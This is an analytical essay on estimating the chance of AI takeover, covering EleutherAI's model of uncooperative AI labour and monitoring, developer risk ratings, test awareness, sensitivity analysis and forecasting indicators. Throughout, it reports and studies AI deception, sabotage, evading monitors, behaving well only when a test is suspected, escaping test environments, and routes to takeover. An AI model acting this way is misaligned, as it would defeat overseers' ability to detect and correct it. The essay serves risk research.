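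Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the dominance doctrine, because a country with submarines that nobody can find can still retaliate after losing everything on land. OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI produces a century of progress in military science every decade. Before the last of twelve planned US missile submarines was first deployed, science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the time it retired. That might make submarines easy to find, but OpenAI doesn't predict that it will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats it as deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage is technically possible. Even if a country could retaliate, that might not deter an AI, because, as Carlsmith notes, the AI may have no "return address" to strike.

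Karnofsky responds to the objection about rivals by arguing that a balance of power between AIs won't protect people if the AIs side with each other. This is a good reply if the question is whether humanity would lose control, but a weaker one if the question is whether a single system would take over, since a coalition of rival AIs is not a single system. Such a coalition might also be fragile, because an AI that expected to lose out after the victory would have a reason to warn people about the plot.

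A second obstacle is that AI depends on human industry. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and Carlsmith notes that large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND thinks an AI could wipe out humanity only if it wanted to, controlled the means, got people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep operating after society collapsed. Killing everyone would also be difficult. In Scientific American, he points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But he thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality.

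These are obstacles to extinction more than to takeover. An AI that still needed miners and power-station workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working. Carlsmith suggests that it could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that is officially confined but effectively in charge, while the AI's code secretly sabotages competing projects. Dependence on human workers could still delay a takeover and give people more time to notice it. This protection will weaken as companies automate more factories, laboratories and weapons.

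Intelligence may also bring less power than many people assume. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes from many innovations spread across the economy, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". An AI that designs weapons far better than any human has a supercapability, but this becomes a superpower only if its opponents lack comparable AI. Some defences might also improve faster than attacks. *Coercive Cooperation*, published in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that AI creates opportunities for unprecedented security, but warns that governments may never take them because a country building up its strength for deterrence looks much like one trying to dominate.

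The argument from copies answers part of this objection, because it requires only human-level ability. Sotala's concept of crucial capabilities answers another part, because an AI could be dangerous while outperforming people in only a few areas. Neither answers Drexler's point that the defenders will have AI too. They may have more of it, unless most of their own systems are also misaligned.

### When copies act as one

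In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs. He counted all the copies of a model as one mind, so about ten minds would be deciding almost everything. If he is right to count this way, a takeover by millions of copies of one model is a takeover by a single system.

Whether he is right depends on the copies' goals. If every copy aims to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, each gains when another succeeds, so they have good reason to work together. If each copy aims only for a high score on its own task, they may compete even though they are identical. Copies that share a goal still need to communicate without people noticing, or predict one another well enough that they don't need to communicate. Carlsmith thinks copies may be able to coordinate and share information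 much more effectively than groups of people. They would also tend to share flaws, since if training gives a model a bad goal, every copy starts with it.

Karnofsky doesn't estimate the chance of takeover by AIs that fail to coordinate, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose his 300 million copies would have a 40% chance of taking over if they acted together. If they split into 1,000 groups with conflicting aims, each group would have 300,000 members, about as many people as a very large company employs. If each group had a 0.01% chance of taking over and all 1,000 tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. But people would probably start shutting down AIs after the first few attacks. If only 50 groups got to try, the chance would be 0.5%.

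The overall probability then depends mostly on how likely the copies are to coordinate. If there is a 50% chance that they do, the overall probability is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or about 20%. If there is an 11% chance, the overall probability is about 5%. In this example, changing that one assumption can move the estimate from Carlsmith's 40% to the superforecasters' 5%, though there is no evidence that this explains their disagreement.

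A takeover by many AI systems depends less on whether they coordinate. In Sotala's "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over one function after another to AIs because the AIs do the work well, until the AIs make all the decisions and people can't manage without them. No AI has to plan this or cooperate with any other. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power and ran most of the economy, even if those AIs competed with one another.

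There could also be a stalemate. If an AI had so many backup copies that people couldn't destroy them all without shutting down the internet, people might share power with it instead. This wouldn't count as a takeover, but Carlsmith doubts it would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

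## How assumptions about control change the estimate

A misaligned system can take over only if people fail to find and correct the problem first. Whether they find it depends partly on how often the system misbehaves. If overseers have a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, they have a 99.9% chance of noticing a system that misbehaves ten times but only a 50% chance of noticing one whose first misbehaviour is irreversible. A good record of catching everyday misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence about the last factor in the estimate, the chance that control fails.

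The odds of a takeover will also change as AI does more of the work of building AI. More capable AI is better at monitoring other AI but also harder to monitor, and faults that nobody fixes may carry over into the next generation of systems. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, modelled these effects in a set of equations. Its plain-language summary, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, argues that such a model helps by shifting disagreement from the overall probability of doom to specific inputs that people can try to measure.

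### Two pools of AI labour

The equations describe the AI labour that goes into developing new AI. Cooperative labour helps to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour produces systems that are harder to oversee, resist correction and tend to have successors like themselves. EleutherAI classifies labour by task, so if an AI behaves uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour counts as uncooperative and the rest as cooperative. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a much better audit, run later on the same system, would flag it.

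Cooperative AIs and human developers sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. Humans and cooperative AIs work against both by detecting misbehaviour and repairing the systems responsible. The uncooperative share of AI labour, *q*, changes as follows:

*q*′ = γ(*U* / *F* − *q*)

*U* = (1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *q*) + *kh* + *pq*]

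Here *U* is new uncooperative labour and *F* is all new labour, so the share moves towards the fraction of new labour that is uncooperative. How fast it moves depends on γ, which reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. The leakage rate, *k*, applies both to cooperative AI labour, 1 − *q*, and to human labour, *h*, which EleutherAI measures relative to AI labour. In the last term, *p* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The fraction of misbehaviour that people have both found and fixed is *f*.

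In EleutherAI's central case, *q* starts at 5%, *k* is 0.062, *h* is 5, *p* is 1 and *f* is 0.28. This makes *U* equal to 0.72 × (0.059 + 0.31 + 0.05), or 0.30. Since *F* is about 5.9, roughly 5.1% of new labour is uncooperative, so the share barely changes from its initial 5%.

But *h* shrinks as AI labour grows, because the model keeps the amount of human labour constant. Once AI does nearly all the work, the same 5% share gives a *U* of 0.72 × (0.059 + 0.05), or 0.078, and an *F* of about 0.98. About 8% of new labour is then uncooperative, so the share rises above 5%. While human developers do most of the work, they dilute the labour that copies itself, even though they leak as much as cooperative AIs do.

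The fraction *f* also changes from its initial 28%. Cooperative labour extends the coverage of monitoring. Uncooperative labour creates blind spots, and so does growth, because larger and more autonomous systems are harder to check. If *f* stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%. In the full model, *f* falls to about 19% and the share settles near 25%.

### Where the inputs come from

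The starting share combines two estimates. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8% of one model's production traffic and 1.6% of a later model's. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though this fell to a fraction of a per cent in more natural scenarios. EleutherAI settled on 2.5% for observed misbehaviour. It assumed that overseers observe half of all misbehaviour, which gives a true share of 5%.

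There is little evidence for the assumption that overseers see half of misbehaviour. In artificial tests, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of hidden side tasks, depending on what they could see. For a decade, organisations have detected about 43% of break-ins to their own computers, but an intruder on a network is only loosely comparable to an AI working for the organisation. The true share today is 8.3% if overseers see 30% of misbehaviour and 2.8% if they see 90%.

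EleutherAI estimated the speed of repair from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with new models, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. EleutherAI guesses that AI labour doubles every five months, so repair is slightly faster than growth. On these figures, 56% of observed misbehaviour is fixed. Overseers observe 50% of misbehaviour, which gives the 28% that is both observed and fixed.

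Nobody has measured leakage, so EleutherAI assumed that the 5% share is stable today and calculated how much leakage would keep it there. Any error in the 5% therefore carries over into *k*.

The value of *p* has the least support. EleutherAI argues that both kinds of behaviour pass to new systems in much the same way, since developers reuse old training methods, and that each pool can copy any strategy the other discovers. This is a reasonable starting point for a world in which uncooperative behaviour spreads by itself, but it describes the present poorly. David Johnston, who led the project, writes in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that there is "almost none" of this self-propagation today. The model still treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, because Johnston expects it to become so.

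### A quarter of the labour pool

EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, though it admits that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The central case ends well above 10%. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 25% |
| Half as much leakage | just under 10% |
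| Self-propagation 30% weaker | about 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring effort | just under 10% |
| Repair six times as fast | just under 10% |
| Extremely fast repair | about 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself | about 1.5% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% stronger | nearly all AI labour |

Repair has sharply diminishing returns because people can't fix what they haven't found. Tripling monitoring effort works better, and EleutherAI takes this as a sign that companies invest too little in safety. That conclusion depends on the rest of the central case being right. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the share is already far below the threshold without extra spending.

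The starting share does not affect where the central case ends up. Fixing every system today would therefore only delay the problem unless leakage or monitoring also changed.

A 3–4% change in one input can turn a bad outcome into a takeover of the whole pool of AI labour, because very little in the model lowers the uncooperative share once it is high. If half of all AI labour were uncooperative, the central equations would make 49.2% of new labour uncooperative, so the share would fall only slightly. A slight advantage in self-propagation would make it rise instead, and nothing later in the model would reverse that. This sensitivity is one reason Johnston doesn't put much weight on the outputs as predictions. His caution seems justified, since the outcome depends on the second decimal place of a number that nobody has measured.

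EleutherAI also drew seven inputs at random from wide ranges and ran the equations forward for each draw. In 35% of these simulated worlds, the share stayed below 10% in the long run. This result, too, depends heavily on self-propagation. The draws for *p* are uniform between 0.85 and 1.35, so about 62% exceed 1.04, roughly the tipping point in the central case. The average draw is 1.10, which gives uncooperative labour an advantage it doesn't have in the central case. A range centred on 1 would presumably have produced more worlds in which the share stayed below 10%.

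Other assumptions make the estimate more optimistic. Leakage and self-propagation stay constant within each simulated world, but in reality they could fluctuate, for example if bad behaviour finds a new way to spread and developers take months to block it. Adding moderate fluctuations lowers the share of worlds that end well from 35% to 29%, and adding large ones with occasional extreme spikes lowers it to 20%. The share falls because a bad period can do permanent damage even after a run of good ones. Leakage could also jump, as in *AI 2027*, where a new model suddenly turns against its developers. When EleutherAI raised leakage to 0.9 to represent this scenario, keeping the share just above 10% required a thirtyfold improvement in both monitoring and repair.

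### Why this isn't a probability of takeover

The other 65% of worlds end above the 10% line, which is not the same as a takeover. Of those worlds, 12% never reach 20%. A world in which 15% of AI labour is uncooperative sounds unpleasant, but people might live with it for a long time. The equations also hold policy fixed, whereas a visible rise in misbehaviour might lead companies to spend much more on safety, or governments to stop the companies. The equations become unreliable when the uncooperative pool is large, because they leave out any direct fight between the pools.

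To turn the simulation's result into a takeover estimate, someone has to add the chance of takeover on each side of the line. Suppose it is 30% in worlds above the line and 2% in worlds below it. The total is then 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 2%, or about 20%. If the 30% is really 5%, the total falls to about 4%. Both the 30% and the 5% are invented, and EleutherAI gives no basis for choosing between them. The previous section's questions about advantage and coordination also matter here, since a large pool of uncooperative labour could belong to one system or to thousands with conflicting aims.

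### Whether anyone would notice in time

On the central path, AI labour equals human labour in about a year, and nothing notable happens at that point. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI does ten times as much work as people. It stays below 20% for more than five years after AI labour matches human labour. The share rises faster in many of the random draws. Among the draws that end above 20%, a quarter cross that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

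EleutherAI asked whether people could tell in advance which path they were on. Overseers in the model see only part of the misbehaviour, so EleutherAI compared the observed rate at two later points with today's 2.5%.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Worlds that end well if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Worlds that end well if it is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 60% | 29% |
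| Five times as much | 79% | 22% |

These readings are useful, but reassuring ones are rare. For the two figures in the first row to average 35%, only about a fifth of the simulated worlds can have a reassuring reading when AI labour equals human labour. A high rate can show that something is wrong, but a low rate can't prove that things are fine, because for every path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

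The warning works because blind spots take time to build up. A sudden increase in uncooperative labour shows up in the observed rate before the labour has much effect on monitoring. Gradual changes are harder to see. This somewhat supports the view, which Carlsmith shared, that people would get warnings before a catastrophe, though in the model nobody reacts to them.

### Why takeoff speed drops out

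Faster progress usually raises a takeover estimate because it leaves people less time to react, but in EleutherAI's model it changes only the timing. In the model's equation, *q*′ is the change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month. Cooperative labour, uncooperative labour, monitoring and blind spots all grow in proportion to the overall rate of AI development, so that rate cancels. If development goes twice as fast, the share follows the same path in half the time.

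This result assumes that repair speeds up along with everything else. EleutherAI got its repair rate, about 1.27, by dividing the five months AI labour takes to double by the four months or so known misbehaviour takes to halve. If AI labour started doubling every two and a half months, but finding the cause of a fault, retraining the system and checking the result still took as long as before, the repair rate would halve. In the model, uncooperative labour would then take over the entire pool. Repairs may well keep pace if AIs do them, but probably won't if they need human approval, a court order or an agreement between governments. In that case, speed matters again for the reasons given earlier.

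### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies rate the risk from their own models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A later Anthropic assessment called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It kept that rating for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

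These ratings concern models that exist now. The rated event also differs from takeover, because an AI could contribute to a later catastrophe by, for instance, spoiling the results of safety research. A "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 is therefore compatible with EleutherAI's central case, in which the uncooperative share stays under 10% for more than two years and then keeps rising. A company on that path could correctly rate every new model as low risk and still face trouble later.

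The August rating comes from an argument structured much like Carlsmith's. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online guide to the 186-page document, Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from severe misalignment it might have missed. It then considers how likely each kind is to exist, how much harm would follow and whether safeguards would prevent it. For known misalignment, the levels are high, low and low.

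Words like these are difficult to multiply. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%, the product is 0.9%. If "low" means 1%, the product is 0.009%, a hundred times smaller. Anthropic may have good reasons not to state numbers it can't defend, but without them readers can't tell which of these it believes, or compare its rating with anyone's p(doom). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the November rating. He describes such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes" but thinks they lead to good decisions most of the time.

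The argument relies most on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to misbehave seriously without the company noticing. If that is true, the absence of serious incidents is good evidence of safety. Several of the other claims also depend on it, so they would weaken together if it were false, as linked premises do in Carlsmith's chain. According to the guide, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of one known incident involving its model Mythos 5 when it published its assessment.

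Outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR, where all three work, had extensive non-public data for its later review of a different section, on automated research.

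### When a model suspects a test

Much of the evidence behind a rating comes from tests, and a test reveals less if the model recognises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned. A test exposes a severely misaligned model 80% of the time, and a well-aligned model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of severe misalignment to 2.2% (0.02 / 0.92). But if a severely misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 8% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance to just 9.3%. Repeating the test many times wouldn't help much if the model recognised it for the same reason every time.

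A well-aligned model might suspect that a contrived scenario is a test, and behave just as well if it didn't. A misaligned model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would produce the same result, so suspicion alone doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, disagree about a case like this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They differ over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

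Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its *Risk Report* (2026) that models' awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company's investor prospectus lists models' awareness of monitoring as one reason their safety is hard to assess.

Test awareness would also distort EleutherAI's inputs. If models behave better when they suspect a test, audits understate the true rate of misbehaviour, and a falling score may partly reflect better recognition of audits instead of better repair. Production traffic should be less affected, which is a reason to give OpenAI's figures more weight than simulated audits. But monitoring real use has its own problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that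 many of the properties of AI models that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Given these AISI results, EleutherAI's central case looks optimistic in assuming that, apart from the effects of uncooperative labour, overseers will keep seeing about half of all misbehaviour.

One way to find out what audits miss is to run new ones on old models. EleutherAI compared successive Anthropic documents and found that the same model's misbehaviour score tends to rise as the audits improve, so the earlier audits had probably missed some misbehaviour. A reader of Johnston's post objected that a more sensitive audit may also raise more false alarms, which researchers would have to track separately. If new audits eventually stop finding anything more in an old model, its true rate should be close to the last measurement. But EleutherAI estimates that major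 releases now come every six months, so if the results took two years to settle, they would describe a model four generations old.

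## Which assumptions move the answer most

Two people can disagree about takeoff speed, decisive advantage and oversight and still give the same probability of takeover, because a high value for one factor can cancel a low value for another. A small model helps to show which disagreements matter. It covers takeover by a single misaligned system, and it splits the chance of decisive advantage by takeoff speed:

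P(takeover) = B × M × [F × A₁ + (1 − F) × A₂] × C

*B* is the chance that someone builds a sufficiently capable system by a given date, *M* the chance that it is misaligned and seeks power, *F* the chance of a fast takeoff, and *C* the chance that control fails. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the chances that the system could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a fast and a slow takeoff, respectively.

The inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the central values are round numbers that someone in the middle of the debate might give: 80% for *B*, 30% for *M*, 40% for *F*, 50% for *A*₁, 10% for *A*₂ and 50% for *C*. The part in square brackets is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26, and the result is:

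0.8 × 0.3 × 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3.1%

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Each row below changes one input and keeps the other five at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Probability of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System is misaligned and seeks power | 30% | 5–80% | 0.5–8.3% |
| Control fails | 50% | 10–90% | 0.6–5.6% |
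| Takeoff is fast | 40% | 10–90% | 1.7–5.5% |
| Advantage possible if takeoff is fast | 50% | 10–90% | 1.2–5.0% |
| Advantage possible if takeoff is slow | 10% | 1–50% | 2.5–6.0% |
| Capable system built | 80% | 50–99% | 2.0–3.9% |

The assumption about misalignment moves the answer most, and the assumption about whether the system gets built moves it least. An 80% chance of building it can't rise by more than a quarter, so news that capable AI will arrive sooner does little to this estimate unless it also changes the other inputs. The chance can rise more when the deadline is short. For example, Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year could still triple.

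Changing any one input in the table keeps the answer between 0.5% and 8.3%. But setting every input to the bottom of its range gives about 0.005%, and setting every input to the top gives about 61%. Few people hold either set of views in full, but someone who is moderately pessimistic about every input can end up much further from 3.1% than someone who is extremely pessimistic about only one.

### When two inputs change together

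Raising the chance of misalignment to 80% adds 5.2 percentage points to the central estimate, and raising the chance that control fails to 90% adds 2.5. Doing both adds 11.9 points, more than the 7.7 from summing the separate effects. Such interactions are common in a model that multiplies its inputs, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others.

A different kind of interaction arises when one input depends on another. Overseers have less time to react in a fast takeoff, so control might fail 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% of the time in a slow one. The average is still 50%, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, but the risk rises to 4.3%:

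0.8 × 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.043

The increase comes from the futures in which a system could gain a decisive advantage. In this model, 77% of those futures have a fast takeoff, so control fails in 68% of them, compared with 50% of all futures. Anyone who estimates the chance that control fails by averaging over all futures will therefore put too low a number into the chain. The link also makes takeoff speed more important. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 90% moves the answer from 1.6% to 8.7%, rather than from 1.7% to 5.5%.

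### One at a time or all at once

Changing one input at a time is common and easy to interpret, but it misses most of the possible combinations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains this with geometry. With three inputs, every combination is a point in a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and all the points it reaches fit inside a ball that fills about half of the cube. The equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the space with ten inputs, and about 8% with the six inputs here.

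Changing one input at a time doesn't show how changes combine. This is a mild problem for an estimate that just multiplies its inputs, since anyone can work out the combinations of extreme values by hand. It is more serious for a model like EleutherAI's, in which a small change to one input can tip the whole system into a different outcome. A list of single changes to its central case can't show which pairs of changes would do the same. EleutherAI tests many more combinations by randomly drawing seven inputs at once.

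A global analysis varies all the inputs together and measures how much of the variation in the output each one causes. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes a widely used method, Sobol' indices, which divides up the output's variance, a standard measure of spread. An input's main index is the share of the variance it explains by itself. Its total index also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. The indices below are for the takeover model, assuming that every value in each range above is equally likely and that the six inputs are independent.

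| Input | Main index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System is misaligned and seeks power | 30% | 44% |
| Control fails | 25% | 38% |
| Advantage possible if takeoff is fast | 11% | 21% |
| Capable system built | 4% | 7% |
| Advantage possible if takeoff is slow | 4% | 8% |
| Takeoff is fast | 3% | 9% |

The main indices add up to 76%, and interactions account for the other 24%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved. The average probability of takeover is now 6.0% instead of 3.1%, mainly because the ranges for misalignment and for advantage in a slow takeoff extend much further above their central values than below them.

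Takeoff speed has dropped to last place by main index. In this model it matters only through the gap between the chances of decisive advantage under fast and slow takeoff. That gap is 40 percentage points at the central values but only about 25 when averaged over the ranges, and in some draws a slow takeoff is more dangerous. If a system could gain a decisive advantage just as easily over ten years as over ten weeks, takeoff speed would not affect the model's estimate. It does matter to someone who thinks that control depends on speed, as the 4.3% example shows.

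### Why the ranking depends on the ranges

*B*, *M* and *C* enter the formula in the same way, so halving any of them halves the answer. A local analysis, which looks only at small changes around the central values, would rank the three equally. Misalignment comes first in both tables only because its range runs from 5% to 80%, a factor of 16. If its range were 20–40%, the answer would vary only from 2.1% to 4.2%, hardly more than it varies with the chance that someone builds the system.

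The first factor, *B*, now moves the answer less than it used to. A range of 10–99%, wide enough to include Wallace's 10%, would move the answer from 0.4% to 3.9%, nearly twice the spread in the table. Recent progress has largely ruled out the low end, so more of the remaining disagreement is about alignment and control.

A ranking of inputs is therefore partly a ranking of how unsure the analyst is about each one. Saltelli and colleagues repeat the econometrician Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may understate the uncertainty in their inputs to avoid an embarrassingly wide range of results. For AI takeover, an honest range may well run from a fraction of a per cent to more than half, and an analyst who wants to publish something more useful could narrow it by understating the uncertainty in the inputs.

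The ranking also depends on assuming that the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, as the premises of a takeover estimate probably are, the Sobol' shares no longer divide the variance cleanly among them. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for such cases. An input's Shapley value is the average of how much it adds to every possible group of the other inputs, so what correlated inputs explain jointly is divided among them.

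The two authors also describe a model of how metals deform under load, in which one of ten inputs explained about 70% of the variation. Research on that input would remove most of the uncertainty. In the takeover model, the leading input is the chance of misalignment, which explains 30% of the variation, so learning its exact value would still leave most of the uncertainty.

### What a piece of news is worth

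People can watch for events that bear on the chance of misalignment, though they can't look up the true figure. The value of information measures how much someone should expect an event's outcome to change their estimate, on average. It is high only if the event has a reasonable chance of going either way and the outcome would change the estimate substantially.

One version uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no question is:

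H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. The value of an indicator is the percentage by which it reduces entropy on average. In the central case of the takeover model, learning that takeoff will be fast raises the probability of takeover from 3.1% to 6.0%, and learning that it will be slow lowers it to 1.2%. Entropy is 0.139 before the takeoff speed is known and 0.4 × 0.227 + 0.6 × 0.065, or 0.130, on average afterwards. The reduction is only 6.6%, even though takeover is five times as likely with a fast takeoff as with a slow one. Learning for certain whether the system would be misaligned would reduce entropy by 28%, largely because this kind of takeover can't happen if the system isn't misaligned.

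In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), working with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), used this measure to look for early signs of catastrophe. The catastrophe was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000, so their figures don't apply directly to takeover.

The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the researchers used these ratings to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while eleven experts who were worried about AI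 answered random selections from the list. For every event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

On average, the superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at about 17%. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each indicator would remove.

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
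| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people against human intentions, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
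| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will become possible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| AI spending is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Most indicators would change forecasts very little. Of the 15 indicators the superforecasters rated, 13 would each remove less than 2% of their uncertainty. No indicator due by 2030 would remove more than 1.3% of the experts' uncertainty. The experts' most informative indicators are due in 2070, which may be too late for a warning if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right that superhuman AI could arrive before 2030.

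Among questions that resolve by 2030, the indicators from the interviews were still, on average, nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. One popular question, whether a language model could beat a top grandmaster at chess, was practically useless to them for predicting extinction.

The two groups also disagreed about how some events would affect the risk. The experts thought, on average, that having no aligned general AI by 2070 would raise the risk by half. The superforecasters thought it would lower the risk by a fifth, perhaps because there might then be no general AI at all.

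### One respondent's half of the risk

The scores depend heavily on a few people. One superforecaster saw a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so the event accounted for half of their total 0.1% risk. Learning whether it happens would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven, whose estimates would barely change on average if it did.

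Even this respondent would probably learn little, because there is a 99.5% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case their estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The rules of probability require someone's current estimate to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is. So an event that would multiply their estimate by 100 can't have more than a 1% chance in their view.

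The rankings are also noisy. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two indicators in the main survey. On the questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' quick scores barely correlated with the ones they gave after more thought. All of them gave the revenue indicator a score of zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer one. Participants also often struggled to keep their conditional probabilities consistent. The study is stronger evidence that near-term indicators are weak than that any one of them is the best.

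Indicators can be more persuasive in combination. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four high-scoring ones: the mass deaths, the exclusion from ordinary life, the pathogens and the power-seeking AI. By then their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had raised their estimates. If all four events happened, the superforecasters would multiply that average by 10.7, to about 10%, which is still lower than the experts' existing estimate.

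In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 worried experts and sceptical forecasters looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best questions that would be resolved by 2030 was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. The groups disagree mostly about things that events in the next few years are unlikely to settle.

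### Which indicators have resolved

The leading indicator about deception has very probably come true, though no one appears to have formally declared any of the indicators resolved. Any one of three conditions would satisfy it, and the easiest requires only that a top lab publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its own state-of-the-art models. The deception that OpenAI's monitors found in production traffic seems to meet that condition.

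The superforecasters had given this indicator a 32% chance of occurring and said that it would roughly triple their estimate of the risk on average. The experts had given it a 66% chance and would have raised their estimate by only about a tenth. But a lab's statistics on its own traffic don't justify tripling anyone's estimate now, even if they meet the written condition. They are much weaker evidence than what the expert who suggested the indicator had in mind, which was a deployed system that did something bad or deceptive and an investigation that ruled out a mistake.

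The power-seeking indicator is closer to being met than its 2050 deadline suggests. Under the rules, an AI that hacks on its own initiative is seeking power, and the models that escaped their test environments have already done that. But the rules also require the developers to try to disable or destroy the model because of such behaviour, and ending a test run probably doesn't count. In October 2024, the 12 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' version of this question put the chance at 70%, compared with 54% for the experts in FRI's study and 38% for the superforecasters.

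Public forecasts of whether people will be excluded from ordinary life are further apart. The Metaculus community forecast for *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, a question of the same name stood at 34% in December 2025 after very little trading.

Prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* don't fit together. They imply a 45% chance of extinction by 2100 if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and 13% if they don't, but 13% if deep-learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of extinction must lie within both ranges, so it can only be 13%. That would be right only if revenue were certain to keep doubling and developers were certain not to shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050.

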